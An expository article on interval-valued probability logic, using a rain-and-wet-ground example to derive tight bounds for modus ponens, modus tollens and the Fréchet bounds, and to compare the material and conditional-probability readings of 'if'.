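# How interval-valued probabilities for premises yield interval probabilities for a conclusion

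## Interval probabilities and the rain example

In logic, an argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. But people are seldom sure of their premises, and doubt about the premises of a valid argument leaves its conclusion in doubt too. Probability logic studies how much doubt passes from the premises to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it rains tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so I will get wet. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain will usually be unsure about getting wet too.

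People often cannot express their doubt about a premise as a single number. Someone may be willing to say only that the probability of rain lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In most cases, this gives an interval for the probability of the conclusion too, and calculating it requires only elementary probability.

### Why someone would state a range

Ordinary probability theory requires a single number for every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) questions this requirement using the example of whether the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone puts the probability at 0.75, it is hard to say why it should not be 0.75001. The same difficulty arises with tomorrow's weather. Suppose one forecast puts the probability of rain at 0.4, another puts it at 0.6, and a person has no reason to trust either one more. This evidence gives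 some support to "between 0.4 and 0.6" but no particular support to 0.53.

In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda distinguishes two reasons a person might give a range. With indeterminacy, the person has no settled view because information is lacking or conflicting. With incompleteness, the person may have a settled view but lack the time, method or self-knowledge to state it exactly. The two forecasts produce indeterminacy. A gardener who has watched the sky for thirty years and can say only "about even" may be a case of incompleteness.

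Philosophers disagree about whether conflicting or thin evidence calls for a range. Richard Jeffrey was prepared to spread probability evenly over the open possibilities and treat the result as a precise description of his uncertainty. Mark Kaplan held that a person who insists on exact numbers in such a position is "not giving evidence its due". For reasoning from premises to conclusions, the range has the clear advantage of adding nothing to the evidence. Someone who starts from [0.4, 0.6] can still choose 0.5 later, but starting from 0.5 makes it impossible to tell which features of the conclusion came from the evidence and which from the choice.

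The endpoints 0.4 and 0.6 are themselves suspiciously exact, but errors in them are easier to control than errors in a single probability. Someone who hesitates between 0.4 and 0.38 for the lower endpoint can choose 0.38, which gives up a little information but asserts nothing unwarranted. A single probability can't be made safer by raising or lowering it.

### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that a person's information allows for its probability, and the upper probability is the largest. For rain these are 0.4 and 0.6. When the two are equal, the person has an exact probability.

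If the probability of rain is p, the probability of no rain is 1 − p, so the largest value for "no rain" comes from the smallest value for "rain". In general, the upper probability of a statement A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A. A range of [0.3, 0.6] for rain therefore means [0.4, 0.7] for no rain. When the range for rain is [0.4, 0.6], the range for no rain is the same. The two lower probabilities then add up to 0.8 and the two upper probabilities to 1.2, although the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to exactly 1 in every distribution.

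The widest interval, [0, 1], is called vacuous because it excludes no probability. It describes someone who knows nothing about a statement and so has no reason to favor any value over another. This differs from assigning a probability of 0.5, which a person has good grounds to do for heads when they know that a coin is fair.

Intervals for separate statements do not always record everything a person knows. For example, Daniel Ellsberg studied choice under uncertainty in 1961 using an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, and blue and yellow each have the interval [0, 2/3]. The probabilities of blue and yellow must also add up to 2/3. Someone who wrote down only the two intervals would lose that fact and might think that both probabilities could be 2/3.

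For this reason the theory's basic object is a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every possibility at once. The set of all distributions that satisfy the stated bounds is called the credal set, a name that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The lower probability of a statement is the lowest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For the urn, every distribution in the set gives blue and yellow a total probability of 2/3, so the set preserves the relationship between their probabilities.

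Such an interval can give bounds on a correct but unknown probability. Alternatively, as Miranda explains, the lower probability can be the highest rate at which a person will bet on a statement, and the upper probability the lowest rate at which they will take the other side of that bet.

### Four possible cases

Take two statements:

- R: it rains tomorrow.
- W: the ground gets wet tomorrow.

The only information about rain (R) is that its probability, P(R), lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The task is to find P(W), the probability that the ground is wet, from this interval and some connection between rain and wet ground.

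A possible case assigns true or false to every statement in the problem. Two statements give four possible cases. Their probabilities, p₁ to p₄, are each at least 0 and add up to 1.

| Possible case | R | W | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and W | true | true | p₁ | A shower soaks the lawn |
| R and not-W | true | false | p₂ | Rain falls on a covered court |
| not-R and W | false | true | p₃ | A sprinkler runs on a dry day |
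| neither | false | false | p₄ | A dry day, no sprinkler |

The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it is true. In this example, P(R) = p₁ + p₂ and P(W) = p₁ + p₃. Nilsson (1986) built a general method on this summation rule in *Probabilistic Logic*. L statements give at most 2^L cases, and usually fewer, because some combinations of truth values are logically impossible. For example, "R and W" cannot be true when R is false.

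Now add the premise that rain wets the ground, and for the moment take it as certain. R then entails W, which means that no possible case has R true and W false. The covered court drops out and p₂ is 0. (If the premise is itself doubtful, a person must also decide what "if" means.)

### Why exact premises still give an interval

Suppose the probability of rain is exactly 0.5. Since p₂ is 0, the case of rain and wet ground has probability p₁ = 0.5. The two cases without rain share the remaining 0.5, and the premises do not determine how it is split between them. If the ground never gets wet without rain, p₃ is 0 and P(W) is 0.5. If a sprinkler wets the ground on every day without rain, p₃ is 0.5 and P(W) is 1. Any split in between is possible, so P(W) can lie anywhere in [0.5, 1].

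George Boole found the same gap in a problem about thunder and hail in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854). The probability of thunder on a given day is p, the probability of thunder and hail together is q, and the problem is to find the probability of hail. Boole's answer is q + c(1 − p), where c is the unknown probability of hail if there is no thunder. Since c can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of hail lies between q and q + 1 − p. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, it lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

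The rain example is the special case in which the first event never occurs without the second, so q equals p and the limits become p and 1. Boole's c is then the probability that the ground gets wet if it does not rain. Neither logic nor a better weather forecast can determine c, but if it were known to be 0.2, P(W) would be exactly 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Exact premise probabilities sometimes determine the conclusion's probability exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that carries over to rain. Suppose that "R or W" has probability 6/7 and "not-R or W" has probability 5/7. The first statement is false only when there is neither rain nor wet ground, so p₄ = 1/7. The second is false only when it rains and the ground stays dry, so p₂ = 2/7. The ground is wet in the other two cases, so P(W) is exactly 4/7. The result is exact because W is false only in the two dry cases,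 and the premises determine the probability of each. Most sets of premises do not determine the conclusion's probability exactly, and Nilsson expected that entailment would usually "merely bound" it.

### From [0.4, 0.6] to [0.4, 1]

With the interval for rain restored, P(R) is at least 0.4. Because p₂ is 0, P(W) = P(R) + p₃, and p₃ cannot be negative, so P(W) is also at least 0.4. The premises set no upper bound below 1, so P(W) lies in [0.4, 1].

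We also need to show that these bounds are tight, since P(W) always lies within [0, 1] too. Tight bounds give the narrowest interval that the premises guarantee for the conclusion, with each endpoint reached or approached by some distribution that satisfies the premises. Here, two distributions in the credal set are enough to show this.

| Possible case | Distribution with the lowest P(W) | Distribution with the highest P(W) |
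|---|---|---|
| R and W | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| R and not-W | 0 | 0 |
| not-R and W | 0 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0 |
| **P(R)** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **P(W)** | 0.4 | 1 |

Both distributions keep P(R) within [0.4, 0.6] and give no probability to rain on dry ground, so both satisfy the premises. Any narrower interval for P(W) would exclude at least one of them. Mixtures of the two columns reach every value of P(W) between 0.4 and 1. An equal mixture, for example, has P(R) = 0.45 and P(W) = 0.7.

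The upper probability of rain does not affect this result. If P(R) were in [0.4, 0.9], or exactly 0.4, the interval for wet ground would still be [0.4, 1]. If instead we know that P(W) is in [0.4, 0.6], the same entailment gives R the interval [0, 0.6], because P(R) cannot exceed P(W) but could be 0 if a sprinkler accounted for all the wet ground. In general, when R entails W, any lower bound on P(R) is also a lower bound on P(W), and any upper bound on P(W) is also an upper bound on P(R).

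If rain is certain, the lower bound on P(W) is 1, so P(W) is exactly 1. This matches ordinary logic, where a valid inference from true premises gives a true conclusion. If the lower probability of rain is 0, wet ground gets the vacuous interval [0, 1].

The usefulness of a result like [0.4, 1] depends on the decision a person has to make. The probability of wet ground is at least 0.4, which may be reason enough to take the cushions indoors. But the result doesn't help someone who would leave the cushions out only if that probability were at most 0.5, because its upper limit is 1.

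Premises can also contradict one another. If R entails W and P(R) ≥ 0.4, adding the premise P(W) ≤ 0.3 leaves no distribution that satisfies all the bounds. The credal set is then empty, and there is no interval to compute. Boole also recognized this problem and devoted a chapter to the conditions that numerical data must meet to come from a possible experience.

### Where the problem comes from

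Boole's limits for thunder and hail are an early example of interval probability. Two lines of work followed Boole and met only late. One dealt with the calculation. In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived explicit bounds for the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" from the separate probabilities of A and B alone. From 1965 the American logician Theodore Hailperin returned to Boole's problem with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The tables above are small linear programming problems, in which the constraints limit the values of p₁ to p₄ and P(W) is the sum to minimise or maximise.

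Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to the same problem through artificial intelligence. Expert systems of the time applied rules collected from specialists. Many of these rules were uncertain, and in Nilsson's view the systems often handled the uncertainty with ad hoc techniques that had little theoretical justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hailperin and Nilsson with the general theorem. If an argument has finitely many premises, and the probability of each lies in a given interval, then there are best possible lower and upper bounds on the probability of the conclusion. Each bound is attained by some probability distribution, and a mechanical procedure finds both from the logical form of the statements.

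The other line concerned what probabilities are. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. Half a century later, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that most subjective probabilities count as "belonging only to some interval of values" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti kept to single numbers. He defined a person's probability through the bets that the person would accept, and required only that no combination of those bets guarantee a loss.

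In 1975 the British philosopher Peter Williams extended de Finetti's approach to lower and upper values. The statistician Peter Walley then developed it at length in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which popularized the term "imprecise probability". Walley's theory starts from betting behaviour and Hailperin's from the logical form of sentences, but both lead to the same calculation for premises like those about rain and wet ground.

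## Deciding what the "if" premise says

The exact meaning of "if" made no difference while it was certain that rain wets the ground. Now suppose this premise is doubtful. A groundskeeper recorded rain on 50 of 100 days. The ground got wet on 45 of the rainy days, and a cover kept it dry on the other five. Going by this record, how probable is "if it rains, the ground gets wet"?

Counting only the rainy days gives 45/50, or 0.9. This is the conditional probability of wet ground given rain, written P(W|R), which is the probability of "R and W" divided by the probability of R. Counting all 100 days gives 95/100, or 0.95, because only the five days with rain and dry ground contradict the claim. This is the probability of the material conditional, in which "if R then W" means "not-R or W" and is therefore true on every day without rain.

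Modus ponens is the inference from "if R then W" and R to W. To see how much the reading of the "if" premise matters, let that premise have the interval [0.9, 0.95] under each reading in turn, and keep P(R) in [0.4, 0.6].

### The interval under the material conditional

Of the four possible cases, "not-R or W" is false only when it rains and the ground stays dry. That case has probability p₂, so "not-R or W" has probability 1 − p₂, and the interval [0.9, 0.95] means that p₂ lies between 0.05 and 0.1.

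P(W) is at least the probability that it rains and the ground is wet, which is p₁ = P(R) − p₂. This is smallest when P(R) is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.1, so P(W) is at least 0.3. W is false whenever it rains and the ground stays dry, so P(W) is at most 1 − p₂, which is at most 0.95. P(W) therefore lies in [0.3, 0.95].

In general, the lower bound on P(W) is the lower probability of rain plus the lower probability of the conditional, minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The upper bound is the upper probability of the conditional. Boričić Joksimović (2021), in *On Basic Probability Logic Inequalities*, credits these bounds to Theodore Hailperin's 1984 paper on probability logic and proves that they are the best possible. P(W) reaches the lower bound when the ground is never wet without rain, and the upper bound when the ground is wet on every day without rain.

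The rain premise may be false with probability as high as 0.6, and the conditional with probability as high as 0.1. In the worst case they are never false together, so the probability that at least one is false is 0.7, which leaves a lower bound of 0.3 for the conclusion.

### The interval under conditional probability

If the premise gives P(W|R) instead, the law of total probability splits P(W) into days with rain and days without:

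P(W) = P(R) × P(W|R) + P(not-R) × P(W|not-R)

The premises cover everything except P(W|not-R), the probability that the ground gets wet without rain. Nobody has assessed it and the other premises don't limit it, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. If P(R), P(W|R) and P(W|not-R) have any values r, c and q between 0 and 1, the four cases have probabilities rc, r(1 − c), (1 − r)q and (1 − r)(1 − q). These are never negative and add up to 1, so every choice of r, c and q gives a possible distribution.

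When q is 0, P(W) is rc, and its smallest value is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. When q is 1, P(W) is rc + 1 − r, which equals 1 − r(1 − c). This is largest when r is 0.4 and c is 0.95, which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.98. So P(W) lies in [0.36, 0.98].

Jahn and Scheutz (2023), in *Generalizing Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, credit Carl Wagner's 2004 paper on modus tollens with the first statement of bounds of this kind. The main ingredient is much older, since Boole's formula for thunder and hail already included an unknown probability for hail without thunder. According to Hailperin, whom Boričić Joksimović quotes, Boole also confused the two readings in a worked example, solving a problem about conditional probabilities when the stated problem was about the probability of conditionals. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006), in *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, give the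 version for interval premises, which is the calculation above.

One distribution for each endpoint shows that both intervals are tight.

| Possible case | Material, lowest P(W) | Material, highest P(W) | Conditional probability, lowest P(W) | Conditional probability, highest P(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and W | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| R and not-W | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| not-R and W | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
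| neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **P(R)** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **"If" premise** | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| **P(W)** | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

The intervals are 0.65 and 0.62 wide, and almost all of that width comes from the days without rain. If the groundskeeper gave the "if" premise a probability of exactly 0.9, the intervals would be [0.3, 0.9] and [0.36, 0.96], both 0.6 wide. Jahn and Scheutz show that, in general, when the "if" premise has an exact probability, the width under either reading is 1 minus the lower probability of rain, as long as the lower bound is not cut off at 0. So a more careful study of how rain wets the ground would narrow the result by 0.05 at most, while a forecast that raised the lower probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.8 would narrow it by about 0.4.

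### Why the upper probability of rain drops out

All four distributions in the table have P(R) = 0.4. The upper probability of rain, 0.6, appears in neither calculation, and it also had no effect when rain was certain to wet the ground. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007), in *Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, call a premise's bound "silent" when it does not affect the conclusion.

The reason is easiest to see by fixing P(R) at each end of its interval.

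| P(R) | P(W), material conditional | P(W), conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.4 | [0.3, 0.95] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| exactly 0.6 | [0.5, 0.95] | [0.54, 0.97] |

Each interval in the second row lies inside the one above it. The "if" premise restricts only what happens when it rains, so it restricts P(W) more when rain is more probable. Every value of P(W) that is possible when P(R) is 0.6 is also possible when P(R) is 0.4. Since the person can't rule out 0.4, also allowing higher values of P(R) adds no new values of P(W).

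Under the material conditional, the lower probability of rain also has no effect on the conclusion's upper limit. That limit, 0.95, comes from the "if" premise alone.

Whether a bound affects the conclusion depends on the other premises. If the groundskeeper also knew that the ground never gets wet without rain, P(W) could not exceed 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the upper probability of rain would matter.

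### The same number under two readings

The groundskeeper's record gave 0.95 for the material conditional and 0.9 for the conditional probability. The material conditional is never the less probable of the two, and the size of the gap is easy to work out. Rain on ground that stays dry has probability P(R)(1 − P(W|R)), so

P(not-R or W) = 1 − P(R)(1 − P(W|R)).

Subtracting P(W|R) from both sides gives

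P(not-R or W) − P(W|R) = (1 − P(W|R)) − P(R)(1 − P(W|R)) = P(not-R)(1 − P(W|R)).

With the record's figures this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Jahn and Scheutz, in *Investigating a Generalization of Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, prove the same identity and list the cases in which the two figures agree, namely when rain is certain and when rain is certain to wet the ground. The previous example gave [0.4, 1] without a choice of reading because R entailed W, which is the second case.

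By the same identity, the doubt about wet ground given rain, 1 − P(W|R), equals the doubt about the material conditional, "not-R or W", divided by P(R). A doubt of 0.05 about the material conditional therefore becomes a doubt of 0.1 about wet ground given rain if rain has probability 0.5, and a doubt of 1 if rain has probability 0.05.

For the whole interval, with P(R) anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], the translation is as follows.

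| What the person means by [0.9, 0.95] | Range for P(not-R or W) | Range for P(W\|R) |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.75 to about 0.92 |
| Conditional probability | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.9 to 0.95 |

So anyone who receives a number needs to know which reading it belongs to. Suppose the groundskeeper means conditional probability and a colleague uses the formula for the material conditional. The colleague's lower bound of 0.3 is correct but weaker than necessary, and the upper bound of 0.95 is wrong, because P(W) could be 0.98. If the groundskeeper instead means the material conditional and the colleague uses the formula for conditional probability, the lower bound is wrong. The colleague would report at least 0.36 when the groundskeeper's information allows 0.3, and someone relying on the ground being wet would be overconfident.

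### The paradoxes of the material conditional

Ernest Adams, a philosopher at Berkeley, began the modern case against the material reading. In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) lists inferences that are valid if "if" is the material conditional but that hardly anyone would make. One goes from the premise that John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane to the conclusion that if he isn't on it, he will be on the 11 o'clock one. But if John had sent a telegram promising to be on the 10 o'clock plane and naming the 2 o'clock as the fallback, the recipient would have good reason to accept the premise and reject the conclusion.

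Adams traced the trouble to the idea that a conditional must be true or false when its "if" part is false. Ordinary usage has no clear rule for such cases, but it has a fairly clear one for bets. A bet that the ground gets wet if it rains is won if it rains and the ground gets wet, lost if it rains and the ground stays dry, and off if it does not rain. On the groundskeeper's record, the bet would be won 45 times, lost five times and off 50 times. The material conditional's probability of 0.95 is the proportion of days on which the bet is not lost, which means counting every cancelled bet as a success. Adams thought this too weak a standard, since a bet can be very unlikely to lose and even less likely to win. The conditional probability of 0.9 is the proportion of wins among the bets that went ahead.

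Pfeifer and Kleiter extended the objection to intervals, using three argument forms that classical logic accepts. The table illustrates them with examples about rain. In the second and third rows, nothing is known about the probability of rain.

| Inference | Conclusion, material conditional | Conclusion, conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| It won't rain (0.4 to 0.6), so if it rains, the ground gets wet | [0.4, 1] | [0, 1] |
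| The ground will get wet (0.7 to 0.8), so if it rains, the ground gets wet | [0.7, 1] | [0, 1] |
| If it rains, the ground gets wet (0.9 to 0.95), so if it rains and the cover is on, the ground gets wet | [0.9, 1] | [0, 1] |

Under the material reading, each premise sets a lower bound on the probability of a conclusion that it does not intuitively support. Under the conditional probability reading, each conclusion gets the vacuous interval [0, 1]. Pfeifer and Kleiter count this in favor of the conditional probability reading, because a bad argument should give no information about its conclusion.

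The record has a similar oddity. The material conditionals "if it rains, the ground stays dry" and "if it rains, the ground gets wet" are both more likely than not, because both are true on the 50 days without rain. The first is false only on the 45 days when rain wetted the ground, so its probability is 0.55. The second has probability 0.95. The corresponding conditional probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1.

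*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) replies that the paradoxes arise because people expect the material conditional to express causes or to describe what would have happened otherwise. On this account, it belongs with indicative conditionals, which record how things vary together. That answers the complaint that "not-R or W" leaves out the way rain wets the ground, but it doesn't answer Adams, whose example about the planes is an ordinary indicative sentence with no causal claim in it. A high probability for the material conditional also doesn't show that two things vary together. Suppose rain has probability 0.05, the cover is nearly always on when it rains, so that P(W|R) is 0.1, and a sprinkler wets the ground on half of the other days. Wet ground is then much less likely when it rains than when it doesn't, but "not-R or W" still has probability 0.955.

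### Do the paradoxes affect modus ponens?

All three inferences in the table end in a conditional, whereas modus ponens has a conditional as a premise and ends in the plain statement that the ground gets wet. Adams proved that if the conclusion contains no "if", any inference that is valid under the material reading is also safe under his own, meaning that high enough probabilities for the premises guarantee a high probability for the conclusion.

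If both premises in the rain example have probability 0.95, the lower bound on P(W) is 0.90 under the material conditional and 0.9025 under conditional probability. In general, the second bound exceeds the first by the product of one minus each premise's probability, which is tiny when both premises are nearly certain. In the running example, rain is far from certain, so the difference is larger, at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

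The material formula doesn't give a false result for the covered ground either. With P(R) at 0.05 and P(not-R or W) at 0.955, it gives P(W) a lower bound of 0.005, which is the probability of rain and wet ground together. The conditional's probability is high because rain is unlikely, and the formula subtracts the 0.95 probability of no rain.

The problem appears when the person learns that it is raining. Someone who keeps the material conditional at 0.955 and raises P(R) to 1 will conclude that the ground gets wet with probability 0.955, but the right answer is 0.1. Adams describes the same situation with two doctors. A person may be confident that Dr. A or Dr. B will attend a patient only because Dr. A is almost sure to come. On hearing that Dr. A isn't coming, that person should give up the "either-or" claim and has no reason to expect Dr. B.

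In the running example the error is smaller but still matters. Under the material reading, [0.9, 0.95] corresponds to a P(W|R) between 0.75 and about 0.92, which is the correct interval for wet ground once the person learns that it is raining. Keeping the old premise gives [0.9, 0.95] instead, so the lower bound is too high by 0.15. If the premise is about P(W|R), [0.9, 0.95] is the correct interval for wet ground, provided the person learns only that it is raining.

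This seems a stronger reason for preferring conditional probability than the paradoxes, because people usually want an "if" premise so they can use it when the "if" part turns out to be true.

### What the material conditional offers

The material conditional has the technical advantage of being true or false in every possible case. Nilsson's logic uses it because the method adds up the probabilities of the cases in which a statement is true, and so needs statements of this kind. The material conditional can also go inside other statements without further theory. For example, "it is not the case that if R then W" means "R and not-W".

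Conditional probability can't be fitted into that scheme by choosing a different statement for "if" to stand for, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1976. Suppose the probability of the statement "if R then W" always equals P(W|R), even after a person learns something new. If the person learns that the ground is wet, P(W|R) becomes 1, so the statement's probability does too. If they learn that the ground is dry, both become 0. Before they learn either, the statement's probability must therefore be 1 × P(W) + 0 × P(not-W), which is P(W). So P(W|R) would have to equal P(W), and rain could never change the probability of wet ground. But if the groundskeeper's record had no sprinkler in it, P(W) would be 0.45 and P(W|R) would be 0.9, so the supposition is false.

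The usual response is to deny that a conditional is a statement of this kind. For instance, Over, Gilio and colleagues (2025) build their logic in *Probability Logic, Inferentialism, and Rationality* on the hypothesis that the probability of "if A then C" is P(C|A). The premise then restricts the probabilities of the cases. In the rain example, it requires p₁/(p₁ + p₂) to be at least 0.9 and at most 0.95, which is enough for modus ponens.

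Under this reading, compound sentences need a separate theory. *Probability Logic* (2019) describes one in which "if A, then if B then C" is not equivalent to "if A and B, then C". Lewis's argument relies on that equivalence when it considers the conditional given wet ground, so it fails in this theory. The theory covers sentences such as "if the cup breaks if dropped, then the cup is fragile". Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017) found in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* that when the first premise is itself a conditional, like "the cup breaks if dropped", the bounds on the conclusion are the same as for a plain premise. The rain example has no conditional inside another, so it doesn't need this theory.

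Another objection to the conditional probability reading, raised by Jahn and Scheutz, is that it requires dividing by P(R), which is meaningless when P(R) is 0. Adams set P(W|R) to 1 in such cases and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. Pfeifer and Kleiter reject this choice because it would give wet ground and dry ground both probability 1 given rain. They follow de Finetti's approach, in which a person assigns P(W|R) directly, as the rate for a bet that is called off if it doesn't rain, so no division is needed. The dispute doesn't affect modus ponens. When P(R) is 0, P(R) × P(W|R) is 0 whatever P(W|R) is, so P(W) depends entirely on the days without rain.

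Jahn and Scheutz also argue that the material reading may sometimes be practical for rule-based systems that use forward chaining. Such a program starts from known facts, applies every rule whose "if" part they satisfy, adds the conclusions to its facts and repeats. The material conditional makes this simpler in one respect, because "if it rains, the ground gets wet" has the same probability as "if the ground stays dry, it hasn't rained", so the program can store one number for both. The corresponding conditional probabilities can be very different. In the last column of the table of distributions, P(W|R) is 0.95, but the ground is dry only on rainy days, under the cover, so the probability of no rain given dry ground is 0.

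But a premise read as a material conditional can go out of date during forward chaining. If the program applies the rain rule because a sensor has just reported rain, the stored [0.9, 0.95] is the wrong interval, as shown above, and the program has to recalculate it. Jahn and Scheutz prove that, given rain, the probability of the material conditional is exactly P(W|R), so a program that updates properly ends up with the conditional probability anyway. They conclude that conditional probability is the correct basis for statistical inference and that modus ponens should not use the material conditional. Both of their papers build on work from 2002 in which Hung Nguyen and colleagues introduced a family of conditionals that ranges from one reading to the other.

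Their second argument, that the material conditional still works when no conditional probability is available, is stronger. Suppose the groundskeeper recorded only the days when it rained but the cover kept the ground dry, and there were eight in 100 days. P(W|R) can't be calculated from this record because the total number of rainy days is missing. But the record does give a probability of 0.08 for rain with dry ground, and so 0.92 for "not-R or W". If tomorrow is like the days in the record, and the forecast for rain is again 0.4 to 0.6, P(W) lies in [0.32, 0.92].

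Without any forecast, the same record gives [0, 0.92] for wet ground, whereas a conditional probability of 0.92 would give [0, 1]. The intervals differ because an upper probability of 0.92 for the material conditional implies a chance of at least 0.08 that it rains and the ground stays dry, and therefore a chance of at least 0.08 that it rains. The groundskeeper's eight recorded cases are evidence for that. Someone who says "I'm 92% sure the ground gets wet if it rains" has usually made no claim about the chance of rain, so reading the statement as a material conditional would limit the probability of wet ground to 0.92 without any basis.

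## Bounds for other one-step inferences

Modus ponens infers wet ground from rain. People also infer no rain from dry ground, or combine two forecasts with "and". The same steps as before give the bounds for these inferences. From here on, an "if" premise is a conditional probability except where the material conditional is specified.

### "And" and "or"

Suppose tomorrow's forecast also covers wind. The probability of rain is in [0.4, 0.6] and the probability of strong wind is in [0.7, 0.8], but we don't know how likely they are to occur together.

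Start with exact probabilities, P(A) = a and P(B) = b. "A and B" can't be more probable than A or than B, because it is true only when both are. For the lower limit, note that adding a and b counts the cases in which both statements are true twice, so

P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B).

The left side is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. The limits for "or" follow from the same equation and from the fact that "A or B" is true whenever A is and whenever B is. Together these are the Fréchet bounds:

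max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

None of the four limits falls when a or b rises, so with interval premises the lower limits use the two lower probabilities and the upper limits use the two upper probabilities. "Rain and wind" gets the interval [0.1, 0.6] and "rain or wind" gets [0.7, 1]. The probability of "rain and wind" is 0.1 when rain has probability 0.4, wind has probability 0.7 and every day has rain or wind. It is 0.6 when rain has probability 0.6 and every rainy day is windy.

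The inequalities go back to Boole and Carlo Bonferroni. Boričić Joksimović credits Fréchet with the first proof that they are the best possible. For n statements, Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* gives the lower limit on the probability that all are true as the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1). If five statements each have probability 0.9, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 4.5 − 4 = 0.5.

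A "best possible" formula can still give an unnecessarily wide interval for particular statements. Frisch and Haddawy (1992), in *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, call a rule quasi-tight if no narrower interval would be correct for every choice of A and B. If A and B are both "it rains", with probability in [0.4, 0.6], the formula gives [0, 0.6] for "A and B", although the right answer is [0.4, 0.6]. Anyone who knows of a logical connection between the statements should therefore remove the impossible cases before calculating.

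"Or" can also appear in a premise. Suppose the probability that it rains or the sprinkler runs is in [0.8, 0.9], and the probability of no rain is in [0.4, 0.6]. The probability of rain is then at most 0.6, so the probability that the sprinkler runs is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It is at most 0.9, because it can't exceed the probability that it rains or the sprinkler runs. This is modus ponens under the material reading, because "R or S" has the same truth values as "if not-R, then S".

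### Modus tollens

Modus tollens is the inference from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "the ground will stay dry" to "it won't rain". Ignoring the forecast for rain, let P(W|R) = x, P(not-W) = y and P(R) = r.

Wet ground has probability 1 − y, and rain with wet ground has probability rx. A part can't exceed the whole, so rx is at most 1 − y. In the same way, rain with dry ground has probability r(1 − x), which is at most y. This gives two limits on the probability of rain:

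r ≤ (1 − y)/x and r ≤ y/(1 − x).

Subtracting each from 1 gives

P(not-R) ≥ max(0, (x + y − 1)/x, (1 − x − y)/(1 − x)).

A fraction whose denominator is 0 drops out, because the limit it came from then holds for every r. The bound is tight because every r that meets both limits is possible. Wet ground without rain can have probability 1 − y − rx, and dry ground without rain can have probability y − r(1 − x). Neither is negative, and the probabilities of the four cases add up to 1.

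Now let P(W|R) be in [0.9, 0.95] and P(not-W) in [0.8, 0.9]. The limit (1 − y)/x is loosest when both premises have their lowest values, which gives 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The limit y/(1 − x) is always at least 8, so it has no effect. The probability of rain is therefore in [0, 0.22], and the probability of no rain is at least 0.78. At the upper bound for rain, the ground is wet only when it rains. Keeping the forecast of at least 0.4 for rain would make the premises contradictory, because the ground would then be wet with probability at least 0.36, and the premises allow at most 0.2.

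The fraction (1 − x − y)/(1 − x) matters when rain seldom wets the ground. Suppose the cover is nearly always on when it rains, so that P(W|R) is 0.1, and dry ground has probability 0.2. The probability of rain with dry ground is then 0.9 P(R), which can be at most 0.2, so P(R) is again at most 0.22.

Under the material reading, the interval [0.9, 0.95] again means that rain on dry ground has a probability between 0.05 and 0.1. Rain on wet ground can have any probability from 0 up to P(W), which is at most 0.2. Adding the two gives [0.05, 0.3] for rain, which is the result of Frisch and Haddawy's rule for this inference. The lower limit of 0.05 is 1 minus the material conditional's upper probability of 0.95.

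Wallmann and Kleiter credit Carl Wagner with the lower bound for P(not-R) under conditional probability but disagree with him about the upper bound. Wagner defined P(W|R) as a ratio, which rules out P(not-R) = 1. On de Finetti's approach, the upper bound is 1.

### Dry ground as an observation

In *Intelligent design and probability reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober denies that modus tollens has any probabilistic counterpart. A hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself, even after someone makes that observation. In the rain example, suppose rain wets the ground nine times in ten and a sprinkler wets it on every day without rain. The ground is then dry only on rainy days, so anyone who finds it dry should be certain that it rained.

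This doesn't conflict with the bound, which depends on the probability of dry ground as well as on P(W|R). If the sprinkler runs on every rainless day, the probability of dry ground is at most 0.1, so the premise that this probability is at least 0.8 is false.

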